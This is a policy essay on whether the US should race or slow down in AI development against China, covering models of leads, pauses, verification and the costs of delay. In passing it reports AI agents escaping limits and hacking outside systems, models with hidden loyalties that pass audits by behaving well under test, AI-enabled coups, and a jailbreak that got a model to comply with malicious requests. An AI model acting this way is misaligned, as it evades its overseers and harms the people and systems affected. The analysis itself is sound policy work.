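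Hacking is the clearest exception, because software can attack other software without factories. Anthropic reports that the developers of the Firefox browser, with access to its Claude Mythos Preview model, fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, Beijing could have used it to break into American infrastructure. Ding partly agrees, because Chinese rules may require companies to tell the government about the flaws they find, but he thinks it is unclear who the rules cover. The Firefox example also shows that a short lead can help defenders, who can fix their software before an attacker has an equally good model.

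Superintelligence might spread much faster than electricity did. A reader of Ding's newsletter objected that Ding hardly considers rapid self-improvement, and a superintelligence could help design the factories and train the soldiers. The factories would still have to be built, though, and until AI can do much of that work, a lead of a few months looks valuable in hacking and fairly unimportant elsewhere. The US would therefore have less to fear from falling slightly behind China, and less to gain from staying slightly ahead.

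### How long a lead would last

Some supporters of racing think a country that lost its lead would never regain it. Thiessen (2026), in *The AI danger that matters most?*, quotes Chris Brose, the president of Anduril, which makes AI-driven weapons. Brose says that during the Cold War, the United States could have answered a Soviet lead in missiles by building more of its own, but that if better AI builds better AI, a country that falls behind may never catch up.

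The best evidence for a lasting American lead is China's shortage of chips. Anthropic cites an analysis of company plans which found that Huawei would produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Anthropic also argues that such a lead reinforces itself, because researchers with more chips can run more experiments and so find better algorithms.

But rivals can copy models they can't develop themselves. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a five-level security scale whose top level would withstand a determined attack by the most capable states. In 2025, most estimates put AI companies at level two or three, and moving up would take much longer than a few months. Aschenbrenner himself warned that Chinese spies could steal an American model able to do AI research. China could then use the model the US had raced to build to start its own intelligence explosion,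 perhaps with fewer precautions.

Distillation is slower than theft, and it doesn't take the copier all the way to the frontier. However, a speaker in Stanford FSI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security* points out that a follower's absolute ability matters as well as the size of the gap. If an American model learns to design biological weapons and China stays six to nine months behind, a Chinese model will be able to do the same after that delay. A constant lead therefore only delays a rival's access to dangerous abilities. To prevent it, the leader would have to use its head start to stop the rival's program.

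Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a decisive advantage may require a very large lead in AI. If AI improves in small steps, a country at step 30 might easily defeat one at step 15 but not one at step 29. An intelligence explosion could create such a lead quickly, but it would also make the leading country more likely to lose control of its AI, and if it did, no country would have the advantage.

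People who fear losing the race often assume that China could easily catch up with the United States, but that the United States could never catch up with China. This may be partly true, because American companies may be easier to spy on than Chinese ones. But American developers could learn from Chinese models too, especially if Chinese companies kept releasing them for anyone to download. Anyone who thinks a Chinese lead would be permanent has to explain why an American lead would be so much easier to lose.

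### Whether the leader would spend its lead on safety

Aschenbrenner's hope requires the leader to slow down when it matters. The model by Armstrong and colleagues partly supports him, since in it the winner takes more precautions when it is further ahead. Ding isn't convinced that a large American lead would be safer, and cites a result from the same paper in which adding competitors can reduce the danger. But that result is about the number of competitors and doesn't show that a bigger lead makes the winner careless.

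A better reason for doubt is that the developers in the model value a lead only because it helps them finish first. A real leader could also use its lead to earn more money, win a war or get even further ahead. The pressure to do so would be greatest during an intelligence explosion, when each month of progress would be worth the most and a pause would do the most good.

The American lead over China would not let any one company slow down without falling behind. If OpenAI stopped for six months, Anthropic and Google would overtake it long before any Chinese company did. The companies could use the national lead to slow down only if they did so together, probably with help from a government that has mostly treated competition with China as a reason not to regulate.

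Anthropic and OpenAI have given up small amounts of time. According to the Center for American Progress, both paused training on their new models but largely restarted once they had strengthened their internal safeguards, and neither adopted a formal pause. This suggests that leading companies will stop to fix a problem they have found, but it doesn't show that they would give up most of a lead because of a danger they only suspected.

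### How much safety rules would slow the United States

In a November 2025 post on Astral Codex Ten, *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, the blogger Scott Alexander estimated the cost of the safety rules in California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a proposed federal law. The rules would mainly require the largest developers to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could help cause mass casualties and report the results.

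Alexander guessed that two nonprofits that do similar tests, METR and Apollo Research, spend about $5 million and $15 million a year, so he allowed $25 million for a company's own testing. He expected GPT-6 to cost between $25 billion and $75 billion to train, so the tests would be at most a thousandth of the total. People at AI companies told him that staffing, complexity and delays would bring the full cost closer to 1 percent. He added another 1 percent for rules that safety advocates might want next, such as outside audits and tracking the location of chips. The United States had about ten times as much computing power as China, so if training cost 2 percent more, the largest American model could be about 9.8 times the size of China's instead of 10 times.

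Alexander takes a tenfold advantage in computing power to be worth a lead of one to two years. If each further multiplication is worth the same amount of time, his figures imply the following losses:

| Change | American advantage in computing power | Lead lost |
|---|---|---|
| Safety rules raise training costs by 2% | From 10 times to 9.8 | 3 to 6 days |
| Safety rules raise training costs by 20% | From 10 times to 8.3 | 1 to 2 months |
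| The United States sells China advanced chips | From 10 times to 2 | 8 to 17 months |

The last row uses a projection by the Institute for Progress, a think tank. Alexander cites it to show that export policy matters far more than safety rules. He notes that David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, opposed safety regulation while working to loosen chip controls. Alexander does think some regulation could hurt the United States. He gives the example of a Colorado law that requires businesses using AI for important decisions to assess it for discrimination every year. Such a law could discourage thousands of small organizations from using AI.

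The estimate is rough, since both 1 percent figures are informal guesses. It also treats a lead in computing power as a lead in time. Released Chinese models have since narrowed the gap to well under one to two years, partly through copying, and the United States has loosened its chip controls. A rule that held up every new model for a month would delay a company by a month however many chips it had. If the lead is only three months, the delay would use up a third of it, unless developers can keep working on the next model while they wait.

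The estimate also covers only inexpensive rules. Alexander accepts that much stricter ones could one day slow American AI substantially, and Amodei's proposal is intended to slow progress. Alexander makes a good case that the United States can require testing and disclosure without losing its lead, but he doesn't show that it could slow down for a year and stay ahead.

Some safety rules might even help the United States. SB 53 requires companies to explain how they protect unreleased models from theft, and location tags on chips would make smuggling harder. Alexander adds that modest rules could prevent an accident that would lead to much harsher rules, as the September 11, 2001 attacks did for airlines.

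### How bad losing would be

The Chinese government already uses AI for censorship and surveillance. In Xinjiang, it has combined facial recognition with biometric data and monitoring of communications to control ethnic minorities. Anthropic worries that better AI would let the government do this with fewer people.

But China could automate repression without winning the race. A model a year behind the frontier might be good enough to read everyone's messages, so an American victory wouldn't protect people in China unless the United States also stopped their government from using such models. China could also export these tools, and Anthropic says it already does. Ding thinks it is a big leap from China keeping pace in AI to authoritarian rule taking hold around the world. He compares the idea that AI would spread authoritarianism to the earlier belief that the internet would make countries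 democratic. Aschenbrenner fears a much worse outcome, a permanent global dictatorship, but that would require a decisive advantage.

Even if superintelligence could give China dominance, a rival country would have to compare that danger with the danger of its own project. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States thinks its project has a 10 percent chance of ending in a loss of control that threatens humanity's survival, and that there is a 20 percent chance China will build superintelligence if the United States doesn't. A government that considers Chinese dominance as bad as human extinction would go ahead, because it would see a 10 percent chance of the worst outcome instead of 20 percent.

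The answer can change if a government considers extinction worse than Chinese dominance. Suppose that China's project would also have a 10 percent chance of losing control, and that China builds nothing if the United States goes first. Holding back then gives a 2 percent chance of extinction and an 18 percent chance of Chinese dominance, while going ahead gives a 10 percent chance of extinction. Going ahead is better only if extinction is less than 2.25 times as bad as Chinese dominance. The physicist Arthur Compton, who worked on the atomic bomb, recalled fears that the first test might ignite the atmosphere and said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity.

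The comparison also depends on how careful China would be. If a Chinese project had a 50 percent chance of losing control, holding back would bring a 10 percent chance of extinction and a 10 percent chance of Chinese dominance. Going ahead would then be better however bad one considered extinction, unless hurrying made the American project more dangerous too.

Anthropic offers some evidence that Chinese developers are less careful. In 2025 only three of 13 leading Chinese AI companies had published any safety evaluation results. When the US government's AI testing center used a common trick to get around models' safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. This shows that the model was easier to misuse, but not that its developers were more likely to lose control of it. The worst known cases of AI agents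 escaping their limits in 2026 involved American models. Chinese projects may well be riskier, but the evidence doesn't show that they are five times as risky, as this example requires.

### When the winner is the danger

The third argument of *The Manhattan Trap* is that an American victory could also end American democracy. Katzke and Futerman reason that a superintelligence able to defeat China's armed forces could defeat the US Army too. The few people in charge of it, whether in a company or a government agency, could then ignore elections and court orders. A race would make this more likely because the project would move quickly and in secret, giving the public and Congress little chance to set conditions.

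Soldiers who can refuse orders protect democracies too. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, many soldiers were slow to carry out their orders, and parliament voted the declaration down within hours. AI soldiers and officials might not hesitate. Aschenbrenner recognizes that anyone who controlled superintelligence would be tempted to crush opposition, and hopes that American checks and balances would prevent it. But courts and legislatures have power only as long as the people who carry out orders respect their decisions.

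*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 paper by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for Forethought, describes three ways advanced AI could help a small group, or even one person, take over a democracy. A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to him. The head of an AI project could secretly build loyalty to himself into systems that the armed forces later adopted. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to plan strategy, hack opponents and design weapons until nobody could resist them.

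The report recommends that developers write and enforce rules against such uses, check their models for hidden loyalties, and share their best systems with several independent groups. It also recommends that governments set principles for their own use of AI, oversee the leading projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from more than one company. If AI from one supplier had a hidden loyalty, systems from another might expose it or refuse to cooperate.

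Each of these safeguards has limits. A model trained to refuse illegal orders would help, but whoever controlled its training could remove the refusal. An army might also not want weapons that decided which orders were legal. A model with a hidden loyalty, like a misaligned one, could pass an audit by behaving well whenever it recognized a test. Sharing the best systems with Congress, courts or rival companies would make it harder for one person to monopolize them, but would also give foreign spies more people to target.

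Racing would make that last conflict worse. To keep a lead over China, a government might merge the leading companies into one secret project and limit access to a few trusted people. That might be the best way to keep China from obtaining American research, but it is also close to the conditions in which Forethought considers a coup most likely.

The risk that an American winner would become a dictator makes an American victory less valuable. If that risk were 20 percent, the protection from dictatorship that people hope to gain by winning would be worth a fifth less. An American victory would still be better than a Chinese one, because someone seizing power in the United States would have to overcome courts, a free press, state governments and an armed population, while China's ruling party already governs without free elections.

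### Whether racing makes the rival race

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that if the United States races to superintelligence, it could provoke the Chinese effort it is trying to beat. If China isn't yet racing, the American effort could convince Chinese leaders that they need to race too, or that mutual restraint is impossible.

They illustrate the choice with payoffs whose order matters more than the exact numbers. Each country gets 3 if neither races and 1 if both do. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. If American behavior had no effect on China, the United States would never do worse by racing, since it would get 3 either way if China held back, and 1 instead of 0 if China raced. The case for restraint in this example therefore depends on influencing China. If American racing made China certain to race, the United States would do better to hold back as long as the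 chance of China racing anyway was below two in three. If American racing raised China's chance of racing only to 60 percent, the chance of China racing anyway would have to be below 40 percent for restraint to be better.

Nobody knows these probabilities, and the indirect evidence is mixed. Anthropic notes that China began its big programs to develop its own chips years before the United States restricted exports, so China's ambitions aren't just a reaction to American policy. Aschenbrenner expects Chinese leaders to take notice when AI starts earning huge sums and automating software work, whatever American officials say. If he is right, rapid commercial progress alone could provoke China. But China is also debating whether it can prioritize safety and still compete, and Alexander suggests that American caution might strengthen those who think it can.

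Opponents of slowing down argue that China would use the time to catch up. Some analysts think this overestimates China. In *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, Vagle (2026) compares the fear to the late-1950s belief that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, when in fact the United States was. The essay *America First* claims that only the United States can produce a frontier model and asks whether it could therefore slow down alone.

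How much the United States would lose by slowing down depends partly on how much China learns from American models. Suppose the United States has a six-month lead and works at half speed for a year. If China keeps its full pace, it catches up. If China slows by a quarter because it has less to copy, it makes nine months of progress while the United States makes six, and the American lead shrinks to three months. There is a limit to how much China would slow, though, because its researchers could still make their own discoveries.

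Hal Brands takes a middle position in AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026). As the title suggests, he thinks the United States has room to slow down, but he wants it to make a serious effort to ensure that China does too. Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib had gone further in early 2025, after DeepSeek matched OpenAI's reasoning models, arguing that China's progress made international collaboration a more rational response than a race.

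Slowing down might do little to reassure China if it came with efforts to hold China back. In his September essay, Amodei also asked Washington to stop sales of powerful chips and chipmaking machines to China, and to restrict Chinese access to data centers abroad. Those measures would protect the lead that he thinks makes a slowdown safe. Beijing dismissed the plan as a Cold War script (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*).

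## Whether the two countries could slow down together

A company can decide to slow down by itself, but a worldwide ban on superintelligence would need the consent of every country able to build it. A wider agreement leaves fewer outside rivals to worry about, but it is harder to negotiate and to check. There are four main options:

| Option | Who has to agree | What they give up |
|---|---|---|
| One company holds back | That company | Customers, and perhaps its place at the frontier |
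| American companies pace themselves together | The leading companies, and probably Congress | Some of the American lead over China |
| The United States and China agree on a pace | Both governments | The chance of a decisive advantage, and some secrecy |
| A global ban on superintelligence | Every country that could build it | The benefits of superintelligence, until someone shows it is safe |

By early December 2026, the American companies and the two governments had agreed on audits, talks and an emergency channel, but none of them had agreed to any limit on how fast AI could improve.

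### What one company can do

In September, Amodei proposed three steps: placing outside evaluators in each company, coordination among companies in democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic took the first step alone. It promised evaluators such as METR the kind of access employees have, so they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and study how it trains its models. Amodei compares them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. By November, Anthropic had begun working with the evaluators.

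Competitors have little reason to trust a promise to go slowly if they can't check it. Evaluators would therefore be useful in any later agreement, though they don't slow anything down by themselves.

Amodei also hopes that other companies will copy good practices. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible for practices that are cheap and attract good engineers, but a company that goes slowly loses customers. In Gan's model, most of the danger remained when only one company slowed down. Amodei admits that a company's example has more influence when it is in the lead, but that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

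### An agreement among American companies

If the leading companies slowed down together, none would fall behind the others. But American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they sell. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agreed to release new models only once a year, a court might treat this like an agreement between oil companies to pump less. The companies might not be able to defend the agreement on safety grounds. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding among its members, and rejected its defense that the ban protected public safety.

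Amodei says only that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will require government support. Companies could probably share testing methods without much legal risk, but an agreement on release dates would be far riskier. Congress could exempt such agreements from antitrust law, or set the limits itself so that companies would be obeying a law rather than making deals with one another.

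Amodei's November essay takes the second route. It outlines a law that would require companies to assess their models' risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. These requirements would mainly give the government information about what companies are doing. The law would also set speed limits, so that AI could not take over its own development completely, and pace progress at the frontier. These restrictions on speed would probably meet the most resistance. Amodei still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

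The White House has so far preferred self-regulation. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the people who signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump on September 29: Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI, and Jensen Huang, then head of Nvidia. The accord describes four layers of control:

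- The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and makes sure that they don't hack into other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls independently.
- An independent committee of the board oversees all of this work and receives the reports.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord says that laws might eventually make sense, but it creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves.

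*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start". Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety, and Huang said that trust and innovation were not in conflict. On the same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would put off selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, has gone further by proposing common limits on capability. But signing an accord about audits doesn't commit Pichai, Zuckerberg or Musk to any limit on speed.

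The accord could still improve safety if the companies followed it. Basu also mentions a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Executives would find it harder to ignore an outside auditor who reported to the board. But nobody could force a company to act on the auditor's findings, or to stay in the accord once that became expensive.

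### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Before Trump visited Beijing in May, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution discussed modest forms of cooperation in an interview with his colleague Ryan Hass (*Can the US and China cooperate on AI?*). He recommended nonbinding safety guidelines, limited sharing of information about misuse, and an emergency hotline. He argued that these required little trust, because terrorists and criminals could use AI against either country. He thought neither country was likely to accept binding limits that could put its armed forces at a disadvantage.

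The two governments have since followed part of this advice. At their September summit in Washington, Trump and Xi agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), which reported no major breakthroughs. The talks cover AI in general, although the White House calls them the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported the White House's claim that both leaders had agreed on the term, but the Chinese government's statement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), uses "AI Dialogue".

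The incident channel could help prevent a war by mistake. If a swarm of American AI agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face broke into Chinese government systems, Beijing might take it for an American attack, and a quick warning from Washington could correct that. But the two governments would have to know about such incidents, and companies have reasons to keep them quiet. As of mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

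On November 10, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the US and China would also share methods for testing advanced models, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. The talks included no commitment to slow down, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again on November 19, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control, according to the state news agency Xinhua (Xiong, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). Trump wanted more cooperation on "super intelligence" but warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews (*Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls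 for safety cooperation*, 2026).

The most specific result came from Bessent, who said the next day that the leaders had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). But in the same interview he spoke both of "any military decisions" and of "major" operations. A drone that chose its own targets in a minor skirmish would break the broader rule but perhaps not the narrower one. Xinhua's account of the meeting includes only Xi's general remark about human control. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that, more than a week later, neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

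Competition continued alongside the talks. Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defense against dangerous Chinese models. Three days before the two leaders met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centers. The leaders are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

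### When pausing would serve each country's own interest

The usual objection to an agreement is that each country would do better to break it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a model of two countries to show that whether this is true depends on how bad they think a loss of control would be. In the model, each country chooses once between racing and pausing, and then one of them builds superintelligence. If that country paused, its AI is safe, and if it raced, there is a 15 percent chance of a catastrophe that hits both.

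In the model, a safe win is worth 1 and a catastrophe is a loss of C. A country that loses to a safe rival gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. Racing improves a country's chance of winning against a rival that pauses, and improves it more when luck, represented by σ, has less effect on the outcome.

Take two evenly matched countries with a W of 1, so that losing is worth nothing, and a σ of 0.2. If both pause or both race, each has an even chance of winning. If only one races, its chance rises to 68 percent. Each country can then expect the following:

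| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0.5 | 0.321 − 0.102C |
| Race | 0.577 − 0.102C | 0.425 − 0.15C |

Each country races if C is below 0.76 and pauses if C is above 2.16, whatever the other does. Between those values, each will pause only if it expects the other to, so the outcome depends on whether they trust each other.

The general formulas use s, the chance that a racing winner avoids a catastrophe (0.85 here), and q, the chance that the rival wins if both make the same choice. With B = (1 − s)/σ, pausing is better when C is above:

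- qW(1 − e^(−B))/(1 − s) − 1, if the rival pauses
- qsW(e^B − 1)/(1 − s) − 1, if the rival races

Now suppose that one country has a 73 percent chance of winning when both make the same choice. The leader will pause alongside a pausing rival at any cost of catastrophe, and will pause even against a racing rival once C is above 0.70. The country behind needs a C of at least 1.57 before it will join a pause, because racing is its best chance to overtake. The likely outcomes are:

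| Cost of catastrophe, C | Evenly matched countries | One country ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Both race | Both race |
| 1 | Both race or both pause | The leader pauses and its rival races |
| 2 | Both race or both pause | Both pause |
| 3 | Both pause | Both pause |

When C is 1, a lead therefore prevents a pause that evenly matched countries might have managed, but when C is 2, it makes a pause secure, because the country behind knows that the leader has no reason to race. China is behind, so on this model a joint pause depends more on how much Chinese leaders fear losing control of AI than on how much American leaders do. That would be a reason for Washington to show Beijing its evidence of AI misbehavior, even if some of it is embarrassing.

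The thresholds also depend on how much the loser gets. If the loser still got 0.3, perhaps because the winner had promised to share new medicines and technology, two evenly matched countries would need a C of only 0.23 to keep a mutual pause, and 1.22 to pause alone. If luck mattered half as much as in the original example, these thresholds would be 1.59 and 8.86. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formulas somebody always builds it, so σ measures uncertainty about who will win.

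In this model, a "pause" means working with full precautions until one country wins safely, not halting permanently. The results therefore support pacing, or a temporary pause, better than they support a lasting ban. The model also assumes the 15 percent risk and leaves out any chance to cheat or to respond to the other country later.

Roussel and colleagues think governments are coming to see a loss of control as more damaging, which would make a pause more likely. They point to public warnings by researchers, opinion polls, and the AI safety institutes that governments set up in 2023 and 2024. The polls may reflect a lasting change, but the government evidence is dated because it includes Biden's order on AI safety, which Trump has rescinded. Two of the seven researchers who wrote the paper work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

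### What inspectors would have to check

A real agreement would have to survive cheating, and secrecy would make that harder, as it does in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Suppose that the United States and China agree to work at half speed, and one secretly returns to full speed. That country gains half a month of progress for every month that nobody notices. Monthly checks would limit the gain to about two weeks, while yearly checks would allow a gain of six months, about twice the current American lead.

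Chips are the easiest thing to check, because few companies can make advanced ones and large numbers of them need a lot of electricity. A detailed draft treaty from November 2025 relies on this. It would have the United States and China lead a coalition that limits the size of training runs, tracks AI chips and monitors their use until superintelligence can be built safely.

How well this would work depends on where the limit is. An Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, can do roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training. GPT-4 probably took around 2 × 10^25 operations in total. The table compares a strict limit of 10^24 operations with a looser one of 10^27:

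| H100 chips | Power needed | Time to reach 10^24 | Time to reach 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 22 kilowatts | 5 years | 5,000 years |
| 1,000 | 1.4 megawatts | 1 month | 79 years |
| 100,000 | 140 megawatts | 7 hours | 9.5 months |

The strict limit would be hard to enforce. A thousand chips use about as much power as a thousand American homes, so a government could hide them in an ordinary building and finish a forbidden run in a month. Breaking the looser limit within a year would take a data center that satellites could probably find. A pacing agreement that covers only the largest models is therefore easier to check than a ban that also covers small projects. But newer chips are several times faster, and inspectors would find it harder to count China's chips as it makes more of its own.

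Inspectors would also have to know what the chips in a declared data center were doing, because the same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions. Training usually moves more data between chips than answering questions does, so sensors on the connections might detect it. But developers now train models partly by having them attempt huge numbers of problems, which looks much like ordinary use. Inspectors could record samples of the work and run them again to check whether the operator had described the work honestly. They would then need equipment that both countries trusted and that didn't reveal the model.

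Research is the hardest part to check. Better algorithms let developers do more with the same number of operations. If software efficiency doubled every six months, as Forethought estimated in 2025, then after three years a run of 10^24 operations would match one that had needed 64 times as many at the start, or about three times GPT-4's total. Any fixed limit would therefore become looser over time. The draft treaty also bans research that leads toward superintelligence, but satellites would detect little of the work of a few people developing a good idea. Inspectors would have to rely on interviews, whistleblowers and spies.

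Research done by AI might be slightly easier to detect, because it needs chips and leaves records. But an AI agent improving a training program looks much like one writing software for a bank. Evaluators working inside the companies could read the agents' records and measure how much computing power went into AI research. American companies might accept this from METR, but China and the United States would each have to admit inspectors whom the other also trusted.

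### What a global ban would add

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it would be safe. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it. In a poll by the institute, 64 percent of Americans agreed that nobody should develop superintelligence until developers could show that it was safe and controllable.

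A ban on superintelligence would cover other countries that might one day overtake the United States and China if the two only slowed down. For now, the two could probably enforce a ban on most other countries, since they have most of the computing power and the leading developers. Enforcement would become harder as chips got cheaper and algorithms improved. A ban would require much more of both governments than slowing down would, and Trump has rejected even global regulation.

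### Why each side suspects the other

Chinese officials have reason to suspect that a slowdown would preserve the American lead. If the United States is three months ahead and both countries halve their speed, the gap in capability stays the same, but China needs six months instead of three to reach the point where the United States is today. A shared ceiling on capability would instead end the lead, because the United States would stop at the ceiling and China would reach it three months later. China therefore has reason to prefer a ceiling, and the United States has reason to prefer a speed limit, even if both want to slow down.

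Amodei's plan adds to the suspicion because it calls for both coordination with China and strict export controls. Chan expected Xi to use the May summit to seek a limit on American efforts to hold back China's AI. The United States could sell China more chips in return for inspections, which would be easier if the chips reported their location. But the chips would help China race ahead if the agreement broke down, and China may not want them enough to accept inspections. Bessent says China has ordered few H200s because it is trying to build its own supply.

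American officials doubt that China would comply, and they have some historical grounds. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention banning biological weapons, which had no inspections, and then ran an enormous secret program. A 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles worked better for many years. It let American and Soviet inspectors visit each other's bases and watch missiles being destroyed, but missiles are much easier to count than research projects.

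China would have similar doubts about the United States, where private companies have hidden incidents and the next president could withdraw from an agreement. Both governments could start with measures that would be useful even if the other cheated, such as counting the chips in large data centers and reporting serious incidents. These measures wouldn't slow AI down, but they would give each government some practice checking the other before its security depended on the results.

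## Weighing the risks of speed against the costs of delay

Slowing down would also lead to deaths if advanced AI would have saved people who die in the meantime. It would postpone economic growth and leave the world exposed for longer to dangers that AI might reduce. Whether a delay is justified despite these harms depends mainly on how much safer an extra year would make AI. Nobody has measured that, but researchers can calculate how much safer AI would have to become to justify the delay.

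### What a year of delay would cost

Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. His father died of a disease that doctors could cure a few years later. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) points out that 170,000 people die every day, or about 62 million a year. He thinks superintelligence could cure all diseases and restore old people to youthful health.

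The medical promise is plausible but uncertain. Nobody has reversed aging in a human. Curing a single disease helps less than it seems to, because old people who escape one disease often die of another soon afterward. Demographers have estimated that eliminating cancer would add only about three years to American life expectancy. Cures also have to reach patients, and tuberculosis still kills more than a million people a year although antibiotics can cure most cases. Bostrom himself doubts that systems just short of AGI would reduce deaths quickly, since new medicines need long trials. Researchers could also keep using existing AI during a slowdown, so the only deaths a delay would cause are those that more capable models would have prevented.

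A slow rollout wouldn't reduce the number of deaths caused by a delay, however. If cures took 20 years to reach everyone, a one-year delay would push every stage of the rollout back by a year. The extra deaths would add up to a full year of the deaths that AI could eventually prevent.

The promised growth is no more certain. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023, published in a journal in 2024), the economist Charles Jones considers AI that raises growth to 10 percent a year. He says he chose such a high number to give AI the benefit of the doubt, since US growth has averaged 2 percent for 150 years. In a $33 trillion economy, one year of growth at 2 percent instead of 10 would leave output about $2.6 trillion lower. If growth then rose to 10 percent, output would stay about 7 percent below where it would have been without the delay, for as long as the fast growth lasted.

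Superintelligence might also help prevent a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) assume that human activity now has about a 0.1 percent chance a year of causing an existential catastrophe, in line with an often-cited estimate. If superintelligence would eliminate that risk, a year's delay would add about 0.1 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe. The added risk could be higher if weaker AI had already made the world more dangerous, for instance by helping people build bioweapons.

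### When a year's delay is worth it

Slowing down for a year is worth it if

fall in catastrophe risk × loss from a catastrophe > cost of the delay + added chance that a rival wins × loss from the rival's victory.

Suppose that only people now alive count, that there are 8.3 billion of them, and that a catastrophe would kill them all. Lowering the risk by one percentage point then saves 83 million lives on average. The 62 million people who die in a year are 0.75 percent of the population, so if AI would prevent every death, a year's delay has to lower the risk by at least 0.75 points. The table leaves out growth and other dangers for now:

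| Share of deaths AI would prevent | Lives lost to a year's delay | Fall in risk needed if rivals also slow down | Fall in risk needed if one country slows alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 62 million | 0.75 points | 1.25 points |
| Half | 31 million | 0.37 points | 0.87 points |
| A tenth | 6 million | 0.07 points | 0.57 points |

The last column assumes that if one side slows down alone, its rival's chance of winning rises by 5 points, and that the rival's victory would be a tenth as bad as everyone dying. For someone who thinks it would be half as bad, slowing down alone would have to lower the risk by 2.6 to 3.3 points to be justified. It would also lower the risk less than a joint slowdown would, because the rival's project would stay as dangerous as before.

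The table counts every death equally, which makes sense if AI would give everyone a very long life. If it gave people only 20 more years, a person who died during the delay would lose those 20 years, while the average person would lose about 60 in a catastrophe. A joint delay would then need to reduce the risk by 0.25 points to be justified, even if AI could help everyone.

Whether a year of safety work would lower the risk by this much depends partly on the initial risk. Suppose each year of work removes a tenth of it. If the risk starts at 10 percent, the first year removes one point, which is enough in every case where rivals slow down too. If it starts at 5 percent, the first year removes half a point, which is enough only if AI would prevent less than two-thirds of deaths. If it starts at 0.38 percent, the superforecasters' median for extinction, no delay could remove 0.75 points. In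 Gan's racing scenario, which assumes a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, one extra month removes about two points. That is more than 30 times the reduction needed to offset the deaths AI would have prevented in that month, even if it prevented every death.

Each further year of delay removes less risk. If the starting risk is 10 percent, a joint delay would stop being worthwhile after three or four years if AI could prevent all deaths, and after about ten years if it could prevent half.

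### Chips that pile up during a pause

Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause in AI research could backfire. For example, companies could keep buying chips during the pause, leaving developers with far more computing power when it ended. AI might then improve in a sudden leap, which would be riskier than steady progress, and society would have had no chance to get used to the models in between.

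In Gan's model, computing power doubles every six months, so a company that halves the share of it used for capability research delays the end of an 18-month takeoff by only about four months. If all the companies stopped capability research for the first year and then returned to full speed, they would have four times as many chips, enough to double the speed of research at any given level of capability. By Gan's formulas, the takeoff would then last about 11 months instead of 18 and end about 23 months from the start, only five months later than without the pause.

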